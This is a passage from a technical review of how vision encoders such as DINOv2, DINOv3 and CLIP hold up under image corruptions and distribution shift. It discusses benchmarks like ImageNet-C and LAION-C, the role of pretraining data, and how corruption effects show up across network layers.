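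The third column supports the same conclusion. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and about 77% as many on corrupted ones, so it lost much of its lead under corruption. DINOv3, DINOv2 and Perception Encoder have larger leads on corrupted images than on clean ones, while SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP lose some of theirs. These comparisons call for caution because some errors on clean images come from wrong ImageNet labels, which no encoder can fix. Such errors make up a larger share of the total on clean images than on corrupted ones, so the clean column understates the strongest encoders' lead.

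Whether an encoder learned from images alone or from image-text pairs doesn't reliably predict its robustness. DINOv3 and DINOv2, which learned without text, were more robust than SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned with it. But Perception Encoder also learned from image-text pairs and came second, while Web-DINO and Franca learned without text and came seventh and ninth. Size isn't a reliable guide either. EVA-CLIP is the largest of the nine, with 18 billion parameters, and Web-DINO has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2, yet both were less robust than DINOv2.

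A good score on corruptions does not guarantee a good score on other covariate shifts. On ObjectNet's deliberately difficult photographs of familiar classes, SigLIP 2 scored 78.6% and DINOv2 66.4%. On artistic renditions, they scored 92.2% and 81.1%, respectively. An engineer could therefore reasonably choose one encoder to handle a dirty lens and another to handle unusual viewpoints.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 were pretrained partly on ImageNet photographs, so their low mCEs may also overstate how well they handle corrupted images unlike those in ImageNet.

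### Nine perturbations and two classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested smaller models but published the loss for each kind of degradation. They used nine kinds from ImageNet-C, each at five evenly spaced strengths. For classification, they used a zero-shot classifier built on CLIP ViT-L/14 and a linear probe on DINOv2 ViT-g/14. The first row below gives accuracy on clean images in percent, and the other rows give the percentage points lost, averaged over the five strengths. Food101 is a dataset of 101 dishes. The means in the last row are calculated from the other rows.

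| | ImageNet, CLIP zero-shot | ImageNet, DINOv2 probe | Food101, CLIP zero-shot | Food101, DINOv2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| JPEG | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
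| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Mean loss | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The paper's text does not match its results in two places. It gives the Food101 probe's loss under frost as 3.3 points, but the accuracies in the paper's table, 94.1% and 85.0%, differ by 9.1 points. It also says defocus blur caused the largest drop on ImageNet for both systems, which is true only of the DINOv2 probe. The table above uses the published accuracies.

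Blur and frost reduce performance the most in all four columns, and contrast changes reduce it the least. The ranking is otherwise not very consistent. For the zero-shot classifier, frost reduces performance less than glass blur on ImageNet but more on Food101, so the ranking can change between datasets even with the same encoder and kind of head.

The DINOv2 probe loses less performance than the CLIP classifier in almost every row, but this comparison can't show that DINOv2 is the more robust encoder. DINOv2's encoder has 1.14 billion parameters against CLIP's 304 million, and its head was trained on labelled photographs, while CLIP's was not. Either difference could account for the gap.

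Whether there is a gap between the zero-shot classifier and the probe depends on the measure. On ImageNet, the average perturbation lowered the zero-shot classifier's accuracy by 4.5 points and the probe's by 1.9, so they retained 93% and 98% of their original accuracy. But the zero-shot classifier also had a higher error rate before perturbation, 31.6% against 13.4%, and the average perturbation raised the number of errors by about 14% for both. On Food101, errors rose by 77% for the zero-shot classifier and 82% for the probe.

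### How strong is a strong corruption?

These losses of a few points may understate the effect of severe corruption, because Liu and colleagues chose strengths meant to reflect realistic image editing. Their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.10, and their JPEG quality never fell below 30. Averaging over the five strengths also mixes mild settings with the worst one.

Chandhok and Tandon (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?*, tested zero-shot classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of a CLIP vision transformer from 94.2% to 87.6% at severity 2 and to 36.3% at severity 5. Fog did much less damage at severity 5, lowering the same model's accuracy to 82.5%.

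Chandhok and Tandon also compared CLIP with CoCa and BLIP2, two models trained to write captions, and concluded that such hybrid models are more robust. However, all these models are now several generations old, and they differ in much more than captioning. The study's average for each corruption can also mislead, because it is the mean of the clean, severity 2 and severity 5 accuracies, so clean accuracy makes up a third of it. For noise on PASCAL VOC, CoCa averages 80.8% and BLIP2 74.8%. But BLIP2 was more accurate at severity 5, falling from 81.0% on clean images to 67.0%, while CoCa fell from 97.0% to 52.8%.

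Severity numbers are an even weaker guide for models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that more severe settings were not reliably harder for these models. Model families had different weaknesses, and robustness didn't follow parameter count. These systems combine an encoder with a language model, so the results don't isolate what the encoder lost. Still, they are evidence against treating "robust up to severity 3" as a specification that carries over from one system to another.

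### How far does the embedding move?

One way to assess the encoder separately from the head is to measure how much a perturbation changes the embedding, without using the head's predictions. Liu and colleagues did this for four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2. They applied the same nine perturbations to images from ImageNet, Food101 and NYU-Depth V2, a collection of indoor scenes with measured distances.

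For each image, they took the embeddings of its perturbed versions and found the two that were furthest apart. If $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ are the embeddings, all of length one, their cosine measure is

$$R_{cs} = \frac{1 - \min_{i,j} \cos(z_i, z_j)}{2}.$$

The paper's "robustness value" is 0 if the perturbation doesn't move the embedding and 1 if the embeddings of the two versions point in opposite directions, so despite the name, a higher value means less robustness.

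Their second measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings:

$$R_{dr} = \min_{c}\, \max_i \lVert z_i - c \rVert.$$

Suppose there are only two embeddings, 20 degrees apart. The straight line between them has length $2\sin(10°)$ and is the diameter of the smallest ball containing both, so the ball's radius is $\sin(10°)$, about 0.17. The cosine measure for the same pair is $(1 - \cos 20°)/2$, about 0.03.

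The two measures can disagree when there are three or more embeddings. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle are as scattered as three points on that circle can be. Their DivergenceRadius is 1, the maximum, but their cosine measure is only 0.75 because no two point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius for this reason, although none of their perturbations came close to scattering embeddings that much.

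Results were mixed for CLIP and DINOv2 encoders with the same ViT-L/14 architecture. DINOv2's embeddings moved less than CLIP's under JPEG compression, noise, fog, glass blur and changes of brightness or contrast, but more under defocus blur, frost and elastic distortion. For JPEG compression on ImageNet, the average radius was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, equivalent to pairs of embeddings about 4 and 10 degrees apart. For defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. The DINOv2 probe had smaller losses under every ImageNet perturbation, which therefore can't be explained just by DINOv2's training method keeping embeddings closer together.

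Network architecture made a more consistent difference. CLIP's vision transformers moved less than its ResNets of roughly similar size under every perturbation and on every dataset. Chandhok and Tandon's accuracy figures are consistent with this. Under the strongest noise on PASCAL VOC, the accuracy of a ResNet version of CLIP fell from 85.0% to 5.8%, about the same as guessing among 20 classes. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes a test of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur.

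### Does a smaller movement mean better accuracy?

Liu and colleagues found that, within a given classifier, accuracy fell approximately linearly as DivergenceRadius grew. Across the nine perturbations, the correlation between the average radius and the average loss of accuracy was 0.92 for the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet and 0.89 for the probe. On Food101, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.93. The cosine measure did almost exactly as well, so the theoretical advantage of DivergenceRadius made little practical difference here.

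A straight line fitted to half the test images predicted accuracy on the other half from each image's radius, with low squared error. Measuring the radius requires no labels, so a hospital or car company could apply a few blurs to its own images and see which blurs move the embeddings most before paying for labels. It would still need some labelled images to fit the line that converts radius to accuracy.

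A link within one classifier doesn't justify ranking different encoders by their radii. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a perfect radius of 0 but be useless. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP only to keep perturbed embeddings near the originals, the radius fell to 0.01 and zero-shot accuracy fell to 0.16%. Robustness depends on how far an embedding moves relative to its distance from the nearest wrong class, and the radius measures only the movement.

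The same problem affects their most surprising result, that larger CLIP encoders generally moved more than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 encoder consistently moved less than the smaller one. Among the CLIP encoders, ViT-L/14 had a larger average radius than ViT-B/16 in every test, and the large ResNet had a larger one than the small ResNet, with a few exceptions on Food101. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of pretraining respond differently to scale.

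That is possible, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of CLIP models and one pair of DINOv2 models. Accuracy was also measured for only one encoder in each family, so the result doesn't show that a larger CLIP model loses more accuracy. A larger encoder may spread its classes further apart, so its embeddings could move further without crossing into the wrong class.

*Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's patch embeddings of 100 ImageNet photographs before and after blurring or reducing the resolution, and found that they stayed closely aligned even when the picture looked badly degraded. However, Liu and colleagues found that defocus blur moved DINOv2's whole-image embeddings more than most perturbations did. These findings are compatible because an embedding can stay close to the original relative to the change in the pixels and still move far enough to change a few percent of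 the answers.

### When the answer is not a class

Estimating depth, the distance from the camera to every point in a scene, requires different things from an encoder. Liu and colleagues added the one-layer depth head released with DINOv2 to the ViT-g/14 encoder and tested it on 654 images from NYU-Depth V2. They measured the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error across pixels, which gives large mistakes more weight.

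| Perturbation | Depth error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | |
| Contrast | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Brightness | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| JPEG, Gaussian noise | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Elastic distortion, fog, glass blur | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Frost | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Frost raised the depth estimation error by about a third, three times the increase from defocus blur. Defocus blur had hurt the ImageNet probe on the same encoder more than frost did. Fog lowered that probe's accuracy by only half a point, but harmed depth estimation as much as glass blur did. This is probably because a classifier needs to recognise only some part of the object, while a depth head must predict depth for every pixel, including those behind the ice. The embeddings also moved most under frost on this dataset, so the link between movement and performance held for depth as well.

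The test reflects real conditions less well than the classification tests do, because frost and fog rarely appear in indoor photos. But it does show that an encoder's corruption score on classification can't replace its score on another task.

Results differ for object detection, where the system must draw a box around each object and name it. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector on an unchanged DINOv3 encoder and tested it on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of distribution shift. The detector scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O. Three rival systems with encoders adjusted for detection scored 64.1 to 65.4 on COCO and 63.6 to 64.0 on COCO-O.

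A higher score on COCO-O than on COCO doesn't mean that the shift helped, because the benchmarks contain different pictures and one may be easier in other respects. Effective robustness is meant to account for this, and Siméoni and colleagues report values of 36.8 for DINOv3 and 34.3 to 34.7 for the other three systems. To within 0.1 points, these values equal the COCO-O score minus 0.45 times the COCO score. On the reference curve, a detector therefore loses more than half its COCO score on COCO-O, whereas all four systems lose almost nothing.

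The curve is so far below every system in the comparison that a value of 36.8 mostly shows that modern detectors differ from whichever detectors were used to set it. The difference of about two points between DINOv3 and its rivals is more useful, but encoder size could also explain it, because DINOv3's encoder has 7 billion parameters and the largest rival encoder has 1.9 billion.

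## Are corrupted images still unseen data for models trained on the web?

When researchers trained networks on ImageNet alone, ImageNet-C tested them on unfamiliar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer does. The web collections used to train today's encoders already contain blurred, noisy, snowy and heavily compressed pictures. A good ImageNet-C score could therefore mean that an encoder has learned to cope with corruption in general, or only that its pretraining data included these corruptions.

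To support the objection, Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found pictures similar to the benchmark's, but the search does not show how common such pictures are. "Unseen" was already a matter of degree before web-scale training, since even a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, which are JPEG files, has seen mild compression.

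The objection may not matter much to someone building a car camera, who needs an encoder that handles fog, even if it does so because its pretraining included many foggy pictures. It does matter for corruptions that nobody anticipated, because a good score on fog may not predict how well the encoder handles them.

### Six distortions meant to be new

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that should be rare even on the web. They sorted photographs from ImageNet's validation set into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and bottle, and removed ambiguous pictures by hand, leaving 4,368. They then used software to apply each of six distortions at five severities, producing 131,040 images.

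| Distortion | What the software does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
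| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | ±50 levels | ±150–255 levels |

The paper's text describes the mosaic settings as the number of tiles per side, but its table labels them as tile sizes. Only tile sizes fit the results, because accuracy falls as the values increase.

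Li and colleagues tuned the severities so that accuracy would fall gradually from nearly perfect to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. At severity 5, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer should do no better than chance. The geometric shapes hide 62% of the object at severity 1 and about 93% at severity 5, which is far harsher than a dirty lens.

Li and colleagues checked the novelty of LAION-C's distortions in two further ways. In one, they found that models were less accurate on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, which they take as a sign that LAION-C is further from the training data. This is weak evidence, because a distortion can also lower accuracy by hiding the object.

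The other check used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through their embeddings:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is a collection's average embedding and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. The distance is 0 if two collections have the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Using a CLIP encoder, Li and colleagues found that the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

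LAION-C's images are therefore less like typical web pictures, but "rare" is probably a safer description of their distortions than "unseen". A million glitched pictures among 400 million would barely change LAION's average, and could still give an encoder plenty of examples to learn from. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the "glitched" distortion is based on a program that anyone can download. Li and colleagues describe searching LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions but not for their own.

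### How did the models compare with people?

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, including large ones pretrained on web data and then fine-tuned on clean ImageNet photographs. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose AI models from 2024, on 48,000 of the images.

For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a darkened booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The warm-up used different distortions so that the students would not get practice on the tested ones. Each student classified 600 images, for 11,400 trials.

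The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities, for a selection of the models.

| | Overall | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA-02 large | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L (OpenAI) | 57.8 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 98.6 |
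| CLIP ViT-H (LAION) | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| BEiT v2 large | 47.7 | 52.4 | 63.2 | 44.8 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average human | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers. The best observer still led on mosaics and, by half a point, on glitched images. The best models led slightly on vertical lines, although people beat every model at the highest severity. The best models led by 18 to 41 points on the other three distortions.

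The overall "best human" figure of 55.2% must combine different people, because each student completed ten blocks of 60 images, five per distortion, and so saw at most two of the six distortions. Only about six students worked on each distortion, and the strict time limit may also have held them back. But each student saw 300 images with the same distortion, which gave them a chance to get used to it.

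A model can also beat a person without being better at recognising the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models use whatever background remains visible between the stickers, for example water around a hidden boat. They measured how often models and people were right or wrong on the same images, using the error consistency

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If a model is right 60% of the time and a person 50%, they will agree on 50% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, $\kappa$ is 0.3. The values in the study stayed below about 0.45, so the models and people often failed on different images.

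### What does success on new distortions say about exposure?

The best web-trained models did not collapse on LAION-C, so the strongest version of the objection, that such models can handle only the corruptions in their training data, is hard to sustain. ImageNet-C scores also help predict how models perform on LAION-C's stranger distortions. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, which means they ranked about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. Li and colleagues emphasise the remaining disagreement, but ImageNet-C would probably not predict LAION-C rankings this well if it measured only exposure to corruptions during training.

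Still, the models were much less accurate on the distorted images. With the same 16 classes, CLIP ViT-H correctly classified 99.8% of the clean images but only 57.3% of the distorted ones.

It's also unclear how much of the success comes from web-scale pretraining. BEiT v2 large trained only on pictures from ImageNet collections and still did slightly better than the average person. The two EVA models, which had the best scores, used collections of roughly 30 and 38 million images, much smaller than LAION. But the training targets for all three came, directly or through another network, from CLIP-style encoders, so they drew on web-scale pretraining indirectly. Both EVA and BEiT v2 learned by masked image modelling, in which the network predicts what belongs in hidden patches of a picture. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with hidden objects. If so, the stickers were not entirely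 new to these models, which had already trained on partly covered pictures. But masking can't be the whole explanation, since BEiT v2 did well on stickers but barely better than guessing on geometric shapes.

To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points. For shapes and stickers, the published results for individual severities don't match the reported averages. For example, they imply an accuracy of about 12% on shapes before fine-tuning, but the main results give 64.4%. The large gains on mosaics and vertical lines are consistent across both sets of results.

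This experiment is the paper's best evidence that exposure to corrupted images can produce a high score. It doesn't show how much exposure contributed to any encoder's ImageNet-C score, because the fine-tuning used many labelled examples of exactly the distortions in the test. These provide a much stronger training signal than a blurred photograph in LAION.

LAION-C will also stop being unseen data if researchers train models on it, which Li and colleagues ask them not to do. *Back to Source* (2026), a paper on test-time adaptation, uses the six distortions as test domains and also applies them to images of unknown classes. This use is reasonable, but a model that has adapted to LAION-C's images is no longer unfamiliar with its distortions.

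### Changing the pretraining data

A more direct way to study exposure is to change a model's training data and retrain it. The best-known early attempt, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), examines why CLIP lost less accuracy than ImageNet-trained networks on sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs. The possible explanations were the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the prompts used in testing and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to give matching images and captions similar representations.

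To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images and text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same relation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift, so the captions added no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues then removed the captions from YFCC-15M, a more varied collection of 14.8 million Flickr images. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using only that class as a label. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted datasets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the full collection with captions. Changing the prompts didn't help beyond what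 lower accuracy would explain, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which was evidence against dataset size as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the variety of images.

These results come from older models that were far less accurate than current encoders. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also points out this limitation, and it still considered the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. Effective robustness can also be sensitive to errors in the test labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a different benchmark, changed the average effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models from −3.7 to +2.1 points. More importantly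 for natural corruptions, Fang and colleagues deliberately left out synthetic noise and blur. Their conclusion may apply to ImageNet-C, but they didn't test this.

"Variety" could also mean either that varied photographs teach an encoder features that also work for sketches, or that the collection simply includes sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether close matches to the test images in the training data explained CLIP's results. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million images and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, measured by the cosine similarity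 of CLIP embeddings, and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was.

When 8.3 million close matches to the test images were removed from the training data, a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. Based on the performance of ImageNet-trained networks, the expected score was only about 14%, so the close matches explained roughly a seventh of CLIP's advantage.

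A year later, several of the same researchers published a result that suggested the opposite (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They noticed that the earlier procedure would remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test sketch but leave many other sketches. When a set was cleaned this way for six benchmarks at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics.

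This time they tried to remove the whole visual domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, used most of these to train classifiers, and kept only images the classifiers could sort with about 98% precision. This gave them one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures.

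| Training set, 57 million images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on a random selection, but slightly more accurate on natural images, so the drop can't come from the model being worse in general. The ratio was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. A score of 17.8% is still well above guessing, so the model did learn something about sketches from natural images, but much less than CLIP's usual scores suggest.

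The two studies are consistent if accuracy on sketches depends on having trained on sketches at all, rather than on near copies of the test sketches. By analogy, training on foggy pictures of other things may account for much of an encoder's accuracy on foggy cars. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other domains, but the analogy with corruptions is uncertain because a sketch loses nearly all of the original object's texture and colour, while a mildly blurred photograph keeps most of them. The LAION-C results also suggest that encoders can cope with some distortions that were rare in training.

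### Unseen by the encoder or by the head?

"Unseen", like "out of distribution", depends on the reference data. Ordinary blur is usually present in the data used to train a web-trained encoder, but is absent from the clean photographs used to train a linear probe. The experiments differ in which of these two training sets contained the shift.

| Experiment | Had the encoder met the shift? | Had the head met it? |
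|---|---|---|
| Web-trained encoder with a clean ImageNet probe, on ImageNet-C | Probably | No |
| LAION-C before fine-tuning | Rarely, if at all | No |
| LAION-C after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| YFCC without captions (2022) | Unknown extent | Unknown extent |
| LAION without close matches (2023) | Yes, in other sketches | No separate training |
| LAION's natural images only (2024) | Hardly at all | No separate training |

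The 2024 experiment comes closest to answering the question about the encoder, but it used zero-shot classification, which takes the head's weights from CLIP's text encoder. Removing a sketch from the training data also removes its caption, so the text encoder had fewer examples for learning what "a pencil drawing of a dog" refers to. Part of the loss on renditions could therefore come from the text encoder.

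LAION-C's main test uses distortions that are new to both the encoder and the head, and its fine-tuning test makes them familiar to both at once, so neither test can separate the effects of the two parts. Radford and colleagues changed only the head when they replaced CLIP's zero-shot head with an ImageNet probe, but they compared the two on different photographs and artworks, not corrupted images.

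None of these studies removes blurred or compressed pictures from pretraining and then tests the encoder on ImageNet-C. Removing them would be harder than removing sketches, because almost every picture on the web has some compression and there is no obvious point at which a soft photograph becomes a blurred one. The question about the head is much easier to test. An engineer can leave the encoder unchanged, train one probe on clean photographs and another on clean and blurred ones, and compare them on new blurred photographs. If the second probe does much better, the embeddings still contained the information and the first probe had not learned to use it.

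## What do the two shifts change inside the encoder?

Training a second probe on blurred photographs helps only if the embeddings still separate cars from trucks in some way, and accuracy figures don't show whether they do. *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, similarly criticizes most linear-probe experiments for using a few benchmarks and reporting only accuracy, which gives little insight into how different encoders represent a shift. Finding out requires examining the steps between the input pixels and the probe's prediction.

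### How fog turns a car into a truck

Suppose a photograph of a car has an average brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 50. Fog mixes every pixel with pale grey, replacing each value $v$ with $0.5v + 100$. The average rises to 150 and the standard deviation falls to 25.

The first layer of a network applies many small filters to the image. A filter that detects edges subtracts the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, so the added 100 cancels out and the filter's output halves. If its outputs on clean training images had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, they now have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

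In a ResNet, these outputs (activations) usually go through batch normalisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation recorded in training. Activations from clean images then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those from the foggy images have an average of (5 − 10)/4 = −1.25 and a standard deviation of 2/4 = 0.5. The next layer was not trained on inputs like these, and it passes the distortion on.

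Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which calculates a separate mean and variance for each patch. This would cancel out a corruption that scaled all of a patch's activations equally, but most corruptions affect some activations more than others. Blur, for example, weakens the response to fine texture much more than the response to broad shapes.

The embedding at the end of the network has moved. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a probe trained on clean images predicts "car" whenever $z_1$ is larger than $z_2$. Suppose also that fog lowers $z_1$ by 3 in every image.

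| Picture | Clean embedding | $z_1 - z_2$ | Foggy embedding | $z_1 - z_2$ | Answer in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car | (3, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | Truck |
| Very distinctive car | (5, 1) | 4 | (2, 1) | 1 | Car |
| Typical truck | (1, 3) | −2 | (−2, 3) | −5 | Truck |

All three embeddings move by the same amount, but only the typical car crosses the probe's decision boundary, the line where $z_1 = z_2$. The truck moves further from the boundary, so the probe's confidence in its classification increases. A corruption can therefore severely reduce accuracy on one class without reducing it on another.

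An auto-rickshaw on a clear day, by contrast, has ordinary edges and colours, so the early filters respond much as they do to a car. Its embedding might be (2, 1.5), which the probe classifies as a car. Nothing has displaced this embedding, because there is no cleaner version of the image that the probe would have classified correctly.

### Does each shift have its own layers?

The example suggests that corruption should show up early in a network and new classes only later. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, looked for the effect of corruption by comparing a ResNet-50's activations on clean ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-C. They recorded the mean and variance of the activations at each layer and measured the difference with a normalised Wasserstein distance. For two bell curves with means $\mu_1,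 \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the unnormalised distance is

$$W = \sqrt{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}.$$

For the edge filter in fog, $W$ is $\sqrt{5^2 + 2^2}$, or about 5.4.

The largest shifts were in the early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the resolution of the network's feature maps. The effect of corruption therefore doesn't just fade after the first few layers. The distance in activations, averaged over all layers, tracked the error rate. Within a single corruption, a straight line fitted to this distance estimated accuracy to within about 1 to 2 points, but a line fitted to a different corruption of the same group (noise, blur, weather or digital) was typically off by 5 to 15 points. So the same distance can correspond to different losses in accuracy, consistent with the table above.

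Wang and colleagues compared how a network responds to new classes and to datasets that look different. They trained a ResNet-18 on four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and recorded the largest activation at the output of each of the network's four blocks. Pictures from the other six classes produced nearly the same early activations as the training classes and differed only in later blocks. Pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, produced very different early activations, but the difference shrank in later blocks.

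That fits the expected pattern, but SVHN isn't purely an example of covariate shift, since its digits are also new classes for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The largest activation is a crude measure, because two images can have the same maximum even when it comes from different filters.

### Evidence from vision transformers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. At each of several layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the layer's activations using only a few of 2,048 possible features. They then compared each test picture's features with the average features of its predicted class, and marked the picture as unusual if the similarity was low.

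ImageNet-C images were easiest to tell from clean ones in the earlier layers. In two-dimensional maps of the features, layers 4 and 7 showed separate clusters for different corruptions, while in the final layer most corrupted images overlapped with clean ones. Images from NINCO, which show classes outside ImageNet, were easiest to detect in the final layer.

So far this matches the ResNet results, but two other datasets don't fit the pattern. ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes as paintings, sketches and other renditions, was easiest to detect in the final layer, although it is a covariate shift. Textures, which contains new classes, was easier to detect in earlier layers. The best layer probably depends on which visual features differ rather than on whether the label is new. Close-ups of textures show few recognisable objects, but they have unusual fine patterns that early layers can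 detect.

The overlap between clean and corrupted images in the final layer could mean that the transformer has removed the corruption, or that it has placed images of cars in fog among clean images of trucks. A map that colours the points by corruption doesn't distinguish the two.

Another of their experiments suggests that the corruption still had an effect. Karmacharya and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, to name the autoencoders' features and then judge whether the most active features fitted each picture. The features fitted ordinary pictures more often than they fitted corrupted or otherwise altered pictures, or pictures of new classes, and the gap was larger in later layers. The researchers warn against concluding that the problem starts in those layers, because an unsuitable feature there may result from a difference that arose much earlier. The same AI model did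 both the naming and the judging, so its mistakes could affect both steps.

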